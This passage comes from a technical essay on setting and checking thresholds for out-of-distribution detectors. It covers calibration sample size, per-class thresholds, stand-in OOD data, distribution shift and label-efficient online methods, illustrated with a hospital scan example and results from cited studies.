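With 100 calibration inputs, two hospitals using the same detector and procedure could differ sixfold in their false rejection rates. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is approximately the number of calibration inputs that fall below the threshold, so a stricter target needs a larger sample to keep the same spread. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 inputs, a target of 1% can easily produce a rate above 1.5%.

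A hospital that needs a limit on its false rejection rate, not just the right average, can choose a lower threshold. To be 90% confident that the rate is at most 5%, it should use the 41st lowest of 1,000 calibration scores, or the 2nd lowest of 100. The average false rejection rate is then 4.1% or 2.0%, respectively. In the running example, thresholds that reject those shares of ID inputs accept about 28% and 39% of OOD inputs, so guaranteeing the same limit with a smaller calibration sample means accepting more OOD inputs. For operators who want to run many tests on one calibration sample, Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that hold at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 inputs and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

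### Why the calibration data must be fresh

The rank argument fails if the calibration inputs were used to build the classifier or the score, because they then look more familiar than new inputs of the same classes. *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) measures how much harm this can do in classifiers that sort chatbot requests by intent. It compares thresholds chosen on the validation data already used to tune the classifier with thresholds chosen on a third of those data, set aside for that purpose alone.

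On a set of banking questions, a score based on cosine similarity had a test AUROC of about 0.90 with either the reused or the held-out data, but its accuracy was 36% with the threshold from the reused data and 84% with the threshold from the held-out data. For a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from each class in the network's internal representation, accuracy rose from 44% with the reused data to 84% with the held-out data. The maximum softmax probability had an accuracy of about 82% with either threshold.

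Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation data. The cosine score may have had a cruder problem. It compares each input with its nearest neighbour in the validation set, so the reused inputs may have been their own nearest neighbours. That would explain why its AUROC on the reused data was a perfect 100% in all seven datasets. Either way, the reused ID inputs scored too high, the threshold came out too strict, and the rule rejected most of the familiar questions in the test. (Both set-ups also used some OOD examples to choose the threshold, so this is not a pure test of the ID quantile rule, but the fault lay in the ID scores.)

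### Checking the target against the result

Testing the threshold on a second held-out sample shows whether it achieves its intended rate. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) report such a check for software that places phone calls and must tell whether a person or a machine has answered. One of their detectors is designed to detect synthetic speech from the sound of the voice. They set its threshold on 881 clips of human speech, which serves as the ID data, and then applied it to 1,324 new human clips and 257 synthetic ones.

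| Target false rejection rate | Measured rate on new human clips | Synthetic clips caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06% (14 clips) | 0 of 257 |
| 2% | 1.74% (23 clips) | 0 of 257 |
| 5% | 3.25% (43 clips) | 1 of 257 |

Kumar and colleagues write that target and result agree to within a point in every case, but in the last row they differ by 1.75 points. The gap is in the safe direction and could be due to chance. If the clips were independent, sampling error alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

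They deliberately left out targets below 1%. At 0.5%, they would expect only six or seven false rejections among 1,324 clips, and the uncertainty in a rate based on so few events is larger than the differences between the targets. They conclude that a tighter target would need about ten times as much human speech. Similarly, a hospital cannot verify a false rejection rate of 0.1% with a few hundred scans.

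### What the rule leaves uncontrolled

The last column of that table is the more important one. The detector met its targets reasonably well but caught almost none of the synthetic clips. Although its AUROC was 0.62, synthetic clips rarely scored below the lowest-scoring few per cent of human clips. A random score would do about as well. It would reject the intended 5% of ID inputs and accept 95% of OOD inputs.

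Working detectors also accept many OOD inputs at the usual setting. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, cite false acceptance rates of 32% to 91% on the 2022 version of the OpenOOD benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The running example's rate of 25% is below that range. Yamada and colleagues propose using human feedback to lower the rate, which requires labels for inputs from the deployed system.

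The false acceptance rate also depends heavily on the classifier's task. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on a wide range of OOD image sets, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of ID images. When the score was the network's largest output before the softmax (the "max-logit"), the average false acceptance rate was 8% for a classifier of house numbers, 39% for CIFAR-10 and 73% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For a single CIFAR-10 network, the rate ranged from 9% on one set of scene photographs to 62% on a set of ordinary photographs.

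Newer detectors still have this problem. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the best of five recent detectors reaches an AUROC of 0.906 when separating CIFAR-10 images from similar-looking images of other classes. If its scores followed two normal curves of equal spread, as in the running example, it would accept about 41% of those other images at the 95% setting. This conversion is rough because real scores rarely fit that assumption.

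An operator with only ID data cannot tell which of these figures applies. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out that trading off false alarms against missed OOD inputs requires examples of both ID and OOD inputs. The impossibility theorem of Franc and colleagues rules out a general way around this requirement.

### One threshold per class

A 5% false rejection rate is an average over classes, and the rate for some classes may be much higher. Classes that are varied or easily confused tend to get lower scores, so a single threshold rejects more of their members. Suppose the hospital's threshold rejects 3% of normal scans and 13% of scans that show Alzheimer's disease. If 80% of ID scans are normal, the overall rate is 5%. At a memory clinic where half the scans show Alzheimer's disease, the same threshold rejects 8%. This kind of change, in which the mix of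 classes differs but scans within each class look the same, is known as label shift.

Guarrera and colleagues measured these differences and tried to correct them by setting a separate 95% threshold for each class. Since the true class is unknown during deployment, the system uses the threshold for the predicted class. The table shows their results for the max-logit score.

| ID data | Share accepted in the worst and best class, one threshold | OOD inputs accepted, one threshold | OOD inputs accepted, one threshold per class |
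|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91% and 98% | 39% | 42% |
| German traffic signs (43) | 76% and 100% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 84% and 100% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 73% and 100% | 57% | 65% |

Other scores can be far more uneven across classes. With a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID data, a single threshold accepted only 0.8% of the inputs in one traffic-sign class. A driver-assistance system with that detector would in effect be unable to read that sign, even though its overall acceptance rate would still be 95%.

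Setting a separate threshold for each class brought the acceptance rate in every CIFAR-10 class to within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. That is too close to be a fair forecast for new images. If the researchers had set each threshold on 1,000 images and checked it on another 1,000, chance alone would have spread the rates by about a point, so they probably set and checked the thresholds on the same images. The remedy is sound, but for ImageNet it raised the false acceptance rate by 8 points, because a class with low scores gets a low threshold, which lets in more OOD inputs that resemble that class.

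Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class divides the calibration data into small groups. For a class with 50 calibration images, the threshold is the second-lowest score, and the realised false rejection rate can plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.6%. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes are a problem for their method. Separate thresholds also don't entirely remove the effect of label shift, since the images predicted to be cats include some misclassified dogs, and the number of those dogs changes with the mix of classes.

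Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*, found the same unevenness on CIFAR-10. To fix it, they give every input two scores, one from a linear classifier and one from its distance to the class average, and fit a two-dimensional normal distribution to the ID scores of each class. The operator then picks one rejection rate, which determines the boundary for each class from its fitted distribution. This needs less data per class than setting the threshold by counting the lowest scores, but the actual rejection rate matches the chosen one only if the scores are close to normally distributed.

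A recent medical study shows both sides of the exchange. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a network to label each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy tissue or one of several known kinds of damage. They kept two categories out of training to serve as OOD data, namely dying cells and flaws in the slides. A single threshold suited healthy tissue but rejected many pixels of known damage:

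| | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known damage rejected as OOD | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| OOD pixels accepted as known damage | 0.7% | 10.5% |
| OOD pixels accepted as healthy | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Part of the difference comes from the acceptance level rather than the classes. The researchers chose the best level for each scheme on validation data, so the single threshold accepted 98.6% of ID pixels and the separate ones accepted 99.6%. Accepting more pixels would by itself reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances.

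Graf and colleagues prefer separate thresholds because known damage is more common than unknown damage. By the cost rule, if both errors are equally harmful, separate thresholds are better as long as fewer than about 71% of damaged pixels are OOD. If a false acceptance is 20 times as bad, the limit drops to about 11%. But a false acceptance is usually mild in this application, because a pathologist still sees the area marked as damaged, but with the wrong label.

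### Stand-ins for OOD data

A developer who has no OOD data can set the threshold using ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, as DeVries and Taylor (2018) did in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. Any labelled validation set contains some of these inputs, and they tend to receive low scores, as OOD inputs do. The developer picks the threshold that best separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones and then uses it for OOD detection.

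They tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks with an extra output trained to estimate confidence. The average of the two error rates was 9.1% to 10.9% when they chose the threshold with real OOD images, and 10.6% to 12.7% when they chose it with misclassified in-distribution images. The threshold from misclassified images was stricter than the best OOD threshold in every test, so the method erred towards rejecting too much. This may not hold elsewhere. Gutbrod's surgical classifier predicted "grasper" more confidently on images of an unfamiliar operation, which could not have been predicted from its mistakes on familiar images. More accurate classifiers also make fewer mistakes to set the threshold with, only about five in 1,000 validation images at 99.5% accuracy.

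Mondal and colleagues hold out whole classes instead. For CIFAR-10, they remove between one and five of the ten classes, retrain the network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. They make ten random choices of classes for each number removed, which gives 50 networks, and look for the detector settings with the best average AUROC. The developer then applies those settings to the original network.

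This procedure tunes the score but does not choose a threshold. A developer could use the same simulated data to choose one, but a threshold from a retrained network might not suit the original network, because the two can score on different scales. The share of ID inputs that the threshold rejects would carry over better, so the developer could find the share that works best in the simulations and use it as α in the ID quantile rule for the original network.

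Mondal's results also show how much the choice of stand-in matters. They tuned VRA, a detector with three adjustable settings, separately on random noise images, on ID images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, and on held-out classes.

| ID data and real OOD data | AUROC, tuned on noise | AUROC, tuned on altered images | AUROC, tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 71.8% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
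| ImageNet, with textures as OOD | 96.0% | 86.0% | 92.8% |

Noise was the worst stand-in for OOD data on one task and the best on the other, perhaps because pictures of textures resemble noise more than photographs of animals and vehicles do. Held-out classes were close to the best on both tasks, but they come from the same collection as the ID data, so they mostly represent OOD inputs that are similar to it.

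A stand-in is misleading when its scores differ from those of the OOD inputs that eventually arrive. In the running example, a developer might set the threshold halfway between the average ID and stand-in scores. This is the best choice if both kinds of error are equally harmful, ID and OOD inputs are equally common, and the two curves have equal spread.

| Average score of the stand-in | Threshold | ID inputs rejected | Real OOD inputs accepted |
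|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (harder than the real inputs) | −0.75 | 23% | 6% |
| −2.33 (accurate) | −1.17 | 12% | 12% |
| −5 (easier than the real inputs) | −2.5 | 0.6% | 57% |

The hard stand-in wastes doctors' time, but the hospital can see that happening. The easy one produces a system that has error rates below 1% in testing, on both the ID data and the stand-in, but then accepts more than half of the real OOD scans. Vojíř and colleagues make a similar but milder assumption. To decide which side of the ID data to reject, they assume that OOD inputs are spread widely around low values of both scores, so an OOD input that scores high on both will be accepted.

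### When the ID inputs change

The guarantee fails under covariate shift, such as the earlier case of a new scanner that lowers every ID score, because new ID inputs no longer follow the calibration distribution. If the scores in the running example fall by 0.5, the threshold of −1.645 is only 1.145 standard deviations below the new ID mean, so the false rejection rate is Φ(−1.145), or about 13%. At a hospital where 900 of every 1,000 scans are ID, false rejections rise from 45 to about 113 per 1,000 scans. A larger calibration sample from the old scanner would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the old distribution more precise.

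The effect on false acceptances depends on whether the scanner changes the OOD scores too:

| Change | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| ID scores fall by 0.5 | 13% | 25% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 13% | 12% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 1.6% | 43% |

The rise in the last row is the most dangerous change because it looks like an improvement. If 10% of incoming scans are OOD, total rejections drop from 12% to 7%. Doctors get fewer pointless referrals, but the system also accepts many more unfamiliar scans.

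Kumar and colleagues measured the errors of a detector with fixed thresholds on inputs that the thresholds did not suit. The detector is part of Asterisk, a widely used open-source telephone system, and decides whether a human or a machine has answered a call by applying fixed limits to the length of the greeting and the number of words in it. The default limits suit people who answer with a short "Hello?". On recordings in which many people said more than that, the detector labelled 65.8% of live humans as machines with the default limits, and 29.8% with the best of 1,152 other settings. The study has no matching figure for short greetings, so it does not show how far the error rate rose, and the limits were defaults rather than quantiles of a calibration sample. But the mislabelled greetings still came from humans, and differed only in form from those the limits allowed for.

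In the mouse liver study, the detector flagged as OOD some healthy liver cells that were low in glycogen, a stored sugar. Such cells look denser and pinker than the healthy tissue in the training data. Graf and colleagues do not count these flags as errors, because the tissue differs from most of what the network had seen. If covariate-shifted inputs count as ID, though, they are false rejections, and a toxicology laboratory would see more of them whenever a drug or a change of diet lowered glycogen.

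An operator who learns of such a change, for instance through monitoring, can restore the guarantee by repeating the four steps with fresh ID inputs from the new conditions. Someone has to confirm that those inputs are ID, and the sample must include inputs that the current rule rejects. If the old threshold rejected 5% of ID inputs and the new one is set to reject 5% of the accepted ones, the new threshold will reject 9.75% of all ID inputs. A third threshold set the same way will reject about 14%.

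## Labelling a few deployed inputs

If a doctor labels incoming scans as ID or OOD, the hospital gets a sample of the OOD inputs that actually arrive, which held-out ID data cannot provide. The hospital can use this sample to limit the false acceptance rate directly. Labelling takes doctors' time, so the hospital has to decide how many scans to label and which ones.

### How many labels a limit requires

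Suppose the hospital wants to accept at most 5% of OOD inputs. It scores n OOD inputs, drawn at random from those that arrive, and sets the threshold at the highest score. The false acceptance rate exceeds 5% only if none of the n scores falls in the top 5% of the OOD score distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so 59 labelled OOD inputs give 95% confidence that the limit holds, whatever the distribution. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian, 2026) credits the framework behind this calculation to the statistician Samuel Wilks. A limit of 1% needs 299 labelled OOD inputs at the same confidence, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), which applies the formula to measurements of radioactivity.

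These counts include only OOD inputs, and nobody knows which inputs are OOD before labelling them. If 5% of the stream is OOD, doctors must label an average of about 1,180 random scans to find 59 OOD ones, or about 1,440 to be 95% sure of finding that many. If 1% is OOD, the average rises to 5,900.

The resulting threshold is safe but rejects more ID inputs than necessary. In the running example, a threshold of −0.685 accepts exactly 5% of OOD inputs and rejects 25% of ID inputs. The highest of 59 OOD scores is usually close to 0, and a threshold there rejects about half of the ID inputs. The highest score also varies a great deal from one sample to the next. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) criticises the method for this variation, using a simulation of 1,000 samples of 59 values each.

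With more labels, the hospital can use the k-th highest score instead of the highest. The false acceptance rate then follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, as the false rejection rate did for thresholds set on ID data. The table gives the largest k for which the hospital can be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate is within the 5% limit.

| OOD labels | Threshold | Average false acceptance rate | ID inputs rejected, on average | ID inputs rejected, central 90% of samples | Random labels needed if π = 5% |
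|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 49% | 25% to 79% | 1,180 |
| 500 | 17th highest | 3.4% | 31% | 25% to 38% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 225th highest | 4.5% | 26% | 25% to 28% | 100,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred OOD labels, but the improvement is uneven because k must be a whole number. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of Wilks's method, which often gives more confidence than the user asked for and stricter limits than necessary. The second-highest score becomes safe only at 93 labels. A hospital with 92 labels must still use the highest score, which rejects about 55% of ID inputs, more than with 59 labels. One more label lowers this to about 42%.

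The calculation also assumes that the labelled inputs are independent. The hospital learns much less from 20 scans of one patient with a rare tumour than from scans of 20 patients. Kumar and colleagues faced the same problem with audio clips, because several could come from one phone call. They put all the clips from a call in either the group used to set the threshold or the group used to test it.

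### Which inputs to label

Random labelling satisfies the assumptions, but when 5% of inputs are OOD, 19 in 20 labels go to ID inputs. Labelling only inputs that look suspicious can reduce that share, but Wilks's formula then no longer applies, because the labelled scores come from a different distribution than the scores of OOD inputs as a whole. McVittie's team study the same problem in medical surveys, where people who survive longer with dementia are more likely to be included. In their simulations, the uncorrected formula nearly always gave too small a sample size, and the resulting limits fell well short of the intended 95% confidence.

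If the hospital labels only the scans it already rejects, those scoring below −1.645, it will never label an OOD scan that scores higher. That threshold accepts 25% of OOD inputs, and the hospital can't discover this by collecting more labels in the same way.

An operator can check a provisional threshold by labelling inputs that score close to it. The cost rule rejects an input when its probability of being OOD exceeds a cutoff set by the two costs, and labels from a narrow band of scores estimate that probability. In the earlier case where 5% of inputs are OOD and a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the running example, 14% of inputs scoring close to −1.645 are OOD. A hundred labels there would include about 14 OOD inputs, so the hospital would know to raise the threshold. At the best threshold, −1.14, the share is down to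 4.8%. An operator who can state the costs doesn't need to know π or the full OOD distribution, as long as the OOD probability falls steadily as the score rises. But these labels can't be used to verify a 5% limit on the share of all OOD inputs accepted, because they don't measure that share.

Anomaly detection research also uses other ways to choose which points to label. *Label-Informed Outlier Detection Based on Granule Density* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one method in which people label borderline points and another, Active Anomaly Discovery, in which they label the most likely outliers. Labelling the most likely outliers finds many true ones per label, but it helps little in choosing a threshold, since almost any threshold would reject them.

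A compromise is to label everything the rule rejects and a random share p of what it accepts. Doctors read the rejected scans anyway, so labelling them takes little extra work. In the earlier example with 10% OOD inputs and a threshold of −1.645, the rule rejects about 120 of every 1,000 scans. With p = 0.2, doctors would also check about 176 of the 880 accepted scans.

The labelling workload under this scheme depends on the stream. If a new scanner lowers ID scores by 0.5, a threshold of −0.685 rejects 43% of ID inputs instead of 25%, and every rejected input needs a label. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves a related result about detecting a rise in a model's error rate. Letting unusual inputs trigger labelling speeds up detection if the harmful change also alters the inputs, but a harmless change in the inputs can trigger label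 requests for nearly every input.

### Correcting for the choice of inputs

When doctors label all rejected inputs but only some accepted ones, the labelled sample contains too few accepted OOD inputs. Weighting corrects this. Let r be the probability that an input gets a label, so r = 1 if the rule rejects it and r = p if the rule accepts it. Give each labelled OOD input a weight of 1/r and every other input a weight of 0. The expected weight of an OOD input is then

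r × (1/r) + (1 − r) × 0 = 1

whichever side of the threshold it falls on. The total weight of OOD inputs therefore estimates how many arrived, and the total weight of those scoring above t estimates how many a threshold at t would accept:

estimated false acceptance rate at t = (total weight of OOD inputs scoring above t) / (total weight of OOD inputs)

Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs reach a system with a threshold of −1.645 and p = 0.2. The rule rejects about 753, and doctors label them all. Doctors also label about 49 of the 247 it accepts.

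| Calculation | Estimated false acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| No weights: 49 / (753 + 49) | 6% |
| Weights in numerator and denominator: 247 / (753 + 247) | 25% |
| Weights in numerator only: 247 / (753 + 49) | 31% |

Without weights, the estimated share of OOD inputs accepted is close to the 5% limit, but the system actually accepts a quarter of them. The last line matters because Vishwakarma and colleagues put weights only in the numerator. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased requires dividing by the number of all OOD inputs that arrived, which an operator cannot know because some were accepted and never labelled. Dividing by the number of labelled OOD inputs instead gives too high an estimate, which errs on the safe side. Yamada and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, weight both the numerator and the denominator.

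Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because each accepted OOD input that doctors find stands for 1/p inputs. If the true rate is 5% and 1,000 OOD inputs arrive, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points when doctors label everything and 1.5 points when p = 0.2. The method also fails if some inputs have no chance of selection, because weighting can't represent inputs that never appear in the sample.

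### Lowering the threshold as labels arrive

Vishwakarma and colleagues turn this estimate into a procedure that runs throughout deployment. The operator chooses a limit on the false acceptance rate, a checking probability p and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Then:

1. Start with the threshold above every possible score, so that the system rejects everything and an expert labels every input.
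2. For each new input, ask for a label if its score is at or below the current threshold. Otherwise ask with probability p.
3. Estimate the false acceptance rate at every threshold on a fixed grid, using all the OOD labels so far.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimate.
5. Move to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If there is none, keep rejecting everything.

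The threshold starts too strict and comes down as labels accumulate and the margin shrinks. If the margin is valid, the false acceptance rate stays within the limit throughout. Because this rate is measured only on OOD inputs, a change in the ID scores or in the OOD share doesn't alter the target threshold.

An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow for this purpose. It covers one threshold at one moment, whereas the procedure searches many thresholds and repeats the search after each input, so it has many chances to be misled by luck. The labels are also dependent, since earlier ones determine the threshold and the threshold determines which inputs get labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a bound for martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value equals the current one. With N labelled OOD inputs and L thresholds on the grid, it gives

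margin = √( (3c / N) × [2 ln ln(3cN / 2) + ln(2L / δ)] )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this margin is large enough at every threshold on the grid and at all times after the first several hundred OOD labels. The factor c, which allows for the noise from weighting, equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of labelled OOD inputs that came from random checks. There are no random checks before the threshold first moves, so c = 1 until then.

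### Why the proven bound needs about 18,000 labels

The procedure cannot accept anything until the margin falls to the limit. For a 5% limit, a grid of 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, this takes about 18,300 OOD labels. If 5% of inputs are OOD, experts have to label about 366,000 inputs to get them. Wilks's method reached the same limit with the same confidence using 59 OOD labels. The difference has several causes, which the table adds one at a time.

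| What the calculation has to cover | OOD labels for a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| One random sample, threshold at its highest score | 59 |
| A general-purpose margin (Hoeffding's inequality) for one threshold at one moment | 600 |
| The larger constant of the martingale bound | 3,600 |
| 1,000 thresholds at once | 12,700 |
| All later moments as well | 18,300 |

The first step is the largest. Wilks's method uses the fact that a long run without false acceptances is very unlikely unless their rate is low, so the number of labels it needs grows as 1/limit. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variability of a rate near 50%, which is much greater than that of a rate near 5%, and the number of labels it needs grows as 1/limit². The remaining steps add labels to make it possible to search for a threshold and update it at any time. Some of these extra labels are needed because the labels depend on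 one another. For a single random sample, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once with the same 600 labels.

After 18,300 OOD labels, the procedure still gains little. The margin takes up the entire 5%, so the estimate must be zero and the threshold must lie above every OOD score seen. In the running example, that rejects about 95% of ID inputs. The hospital would need at least 74,000 OOD labels to get this down to 36%. It would do better with 500 labels if it were willing to collect one random sample and set the threshold once.

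### The tuned bound

In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues used a smaller margin of the same form. They replaced the constants, dropped the term for the size of the grid and set δ to 0.2. They chose the constants by simulating estimates of a coin's bias and looking for values that kept failures below 5%. The simulation involves only one rate, while the procedure compares many thresholds, so the simulation doesn't show that the proven guarantee holds for the smaller margin.

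The smaller margin makes the method usable. On simulated scores, with ID and OOD curves 2.9 standard deviations apart and a 5% limit, the first threshold appeared after the following numbers of inputs:

| OOD share | Inputs before the system accepts anything | OOD inputs among them | Inputs before the false acceptance rate stays within 1 point of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |
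| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |

The waiting time depends almost entirely on how long it takes for about 354 OOD inputs to arrive. The figures in the last column are averages over ten runs, and the runs vary widely, with standard deviations of more than 20,000 inputs.

In these tests, and in others with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method kept false acceptances at or below 5%. With the fixed threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, false acceptances far exceeded that limit. They sometimes exceeded it too when the method used the estimate with no safety margin, which shows that some margin is necessary even if the proven one is far too large.

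### Relearning the score as well

A better threshold cannot help much if the score barely separates ID from OOD inputs. Yamada's team therefore use the labels to update both the score and the threshold in their method, ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold). It starts with an existing score and collects labels in the same way as Vishwakarma's procedure. It trains a small neural network on the classifier's internal features to produce a new score, after every 100 new OOD labels at first and less often later. Training rewards accepting ID inputs and penalises accepting OOD ones. ASAT then discards the threshold from training, which is not guaranteed to respect the limit, and finds a safe one with Vishwakarma's procedure. It adopts the new score only if the share of ID inputs accepted rises by more than sampling error could explain.

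With CIFAR-10 as ID data and similar-looking images as OOD data, ASAT took longer than the fixed-score method to accept its first inputs because it uses a wider margin. It later surpassed the best result that the original score could have achieved at a 5% false acceptance rate. Yamada and colleagues report that when both methods started from the energy score, another common function of a network's outputs, ASAT improved the share of ID inputs accepted by the end of the run by more than 40%. Both methods kept false acceptances below 5%.

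The experiments test a different version of ASAT from the one the theorem covers. The theorem's version sets the threshold for a new score using only labels collected after that score was trained, and keeps the old score in use until the new one has a safe threshold. The experiments reuse the training labels to set the threshold, switch to the new score at once and use a tuned margin instead of the proven one. Reusing the labels could make the new score look better than it is, for the same reason that Khosla and Gangadharaiah's reused validation data gave misleading thresholds. Yamada and colleagues write that they do not yet understand why reusing them works well in practice. With the proven margin, a grid of 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, a newly trained score would need about 33,000 fresh OOD labels before it could accept any input.

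Their tests on simulated scores used 100,000 inputs per run, 20% of them OOD. With a 5% limit, experts labelled about 36,000 inputs when p was 0.05 and about 60,000 when p was 0.4. The final error rates were almost the same, so the extra checks made little difference in this stable setting. About 29,000 of the labels would be needed at any p, because a threshold that accepts 4% of OOD inputs and 87% of ID inputs refers that many to experts. With a 1% limit, the system accepted nothing for the first 66,000 inputs, and at the end it accepted only 50% of ID inputs, when the best possible threshold would have accepted 71%.

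### When the OOD inputs change

The guarantees of both methods assume that OOD inputs keep coming from the same distribution. If inputs that are harder to detect replace them, the old labels keep the estimate too low and the system accepts too many of them. To handle this, both teams use only the most recent OOD labels, and they tested this by changing the OOD data halfway through a stream of 100,000 inputs.

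When Yamada and colleagues switched from easy OOD images, such as handwritten digits and textures, to images resembling CIFAR-10, the false acceptance rate temporarily rose above 5%. It did not exceed 5% when they made the opposite switch. In another test, the OOD data changed from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100. ASAT's violation was at first larger than that of the fixed-score method because its score had specialised in the earlier OOD inputs. ASAT then recovered quickly and accepted more ID inputs than the fixed-score method.

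They compared windows of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 OOD labels. Shorter windows adapted faster but led to stricter thresholds, because the margin cannot shrink below its value for a full window. With their tuned constants, and ignoring the noise from weighting, the smallest possible margin is about 1.8 percentage points for 5,000 labels and 1.0 for 15,000. Under a 5% limit, the running example would then reject at least 32% of ID inputs with the 5,000-label window and 28% with the 15,000-label window, compared with the ideal 25%. The proven margin needs 18,300 OOD labels before the system can accept a single input, so with any of these windows the system would reject everything indefinitely. If OOD inputs are rare, even 5,000 OOD labels cover a long period, at least 100,000 inputs when π is 5%.

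Vishwakarma and colleagues also try an explicit alarm. The system declares a change when the estimated false acceptance rate minus the margin exceeds the limit, then empties the window and goes back to rejecting every input. This ends the violation at once, but experts must again label every input until the system has a new threshold. In their simulation, a window of 10,000 gave the best balance between detecting the change early and recovering a good threshold.

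### Methods with a small label budget

Few hospitals could label a third of their scans to set a threshold. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) limit doctors to reviewing at most 5% of a medical image stream. Their method sets a provisional boundary with Otsu's rule, which splits the observed scores into two groups. It then requests labels for inputs that score just above the boundary, where an OOD input is most likely to be accepted by mistake. The doctor gives a diagnosis, and the system checks whether it is one of the classifier's classes.

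CHILD uses these labels to adjust later scores. It compares each new image with the most similar confirmed ID image and the most similar confirmed OOD image, and raises or lowers the score according to which is closer. If the resemblance is very strong, it adds a further fixed amount in the same direction. On four collections of skin and tissue images, this cut the average FPR95 from 72.63% to 60.26% and raised AUROC from 75.53% to 81.85%. The averages conceal large differences:

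| FPR95 | No labels | 5% chosen at random | 5% chosen by CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin) | 85.4% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
| SD-198 (skin) | 75.7% | 82.0% | 73.7% |
| NCT-CRC (bowel tissue) | 51.3% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 78.1% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Average | 72.6% | 62.5% | 60.3% |

Both columns with labels use the same score adjustment, so most of the average gain comes from the adjustment and only about two points from choosing which images to label. On the bowel tissue images, labelling randomly chosen images worked better than choosing them carefully. Careful choice seems to have been more of a safeguard, since labelling randomly chosen images gave worse results than using no labels on two of the collections.

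Both metrics describe how well the adjusted scores rank inputs. A hospital that fixed its threshold beforehand could see quite different error rates, because CHILD changes the scores but not the threshold. Weighting CHILD's labels cannot correct this, because inputs outside the review band are never selected. The hospital would need a separate random sample to measure its false acceptance rate.

Another option is to collect a pool of deployed inputs first, then label some of them and retrain. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) uses half of a fixed number of labels to search for the score at which OOD inputs become as common as all others, and the other half on inputs either side of that score. It then retrains both the classifier and the detector. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and textures as OOD data, 500 labels chosen this way gave a false acceptance rate of 4.7%, compared with 9.5% for labels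 near the usual 95% threshold and 8.5% for labels on the most OOD-looking inputs. The rate was 14.8% with 100 labels and 2.0% with 2,000.

AHA searches for the score that is the best threshold under the cost rule when both errors are equally harmful. Bai and colleagues use this score only to decide what to label. They set the final threshold to accept 95% of ID test images, so their labels improve the scoring but don't guarantee a limit on the false acceptance rate. A hospital with few OOD scans may be better off not using the equal-cost threshold anyway, because in the running example it accepts more than half of OOD inputs when π is 5%.

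Some systems use their own decisions as labels instead of asking doctors. When Ye and colleagues replaced the doctors' labels with the system's own decisions, average FPR95 fell only to 70.4%. Balachandran proves that a detector that learns from the inputs it has accepted can reinforce its own mistakes. Each wrongly accepted input makes similar ones look more familiar, and once the share of OOD inputs passes a critical level, the fraction of wrong acceptances can jump. Correct labels from outside the system break this loop.

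### Wrong labels and missing kinds of OOD input

All the calculations so far assume perfect labels, and the experiments barely test that assumption. Ye's team used the benchmarks' annotations in place of doctors' answers. Yamada and colleagues assume expert labels and leave noisy labels to future work.

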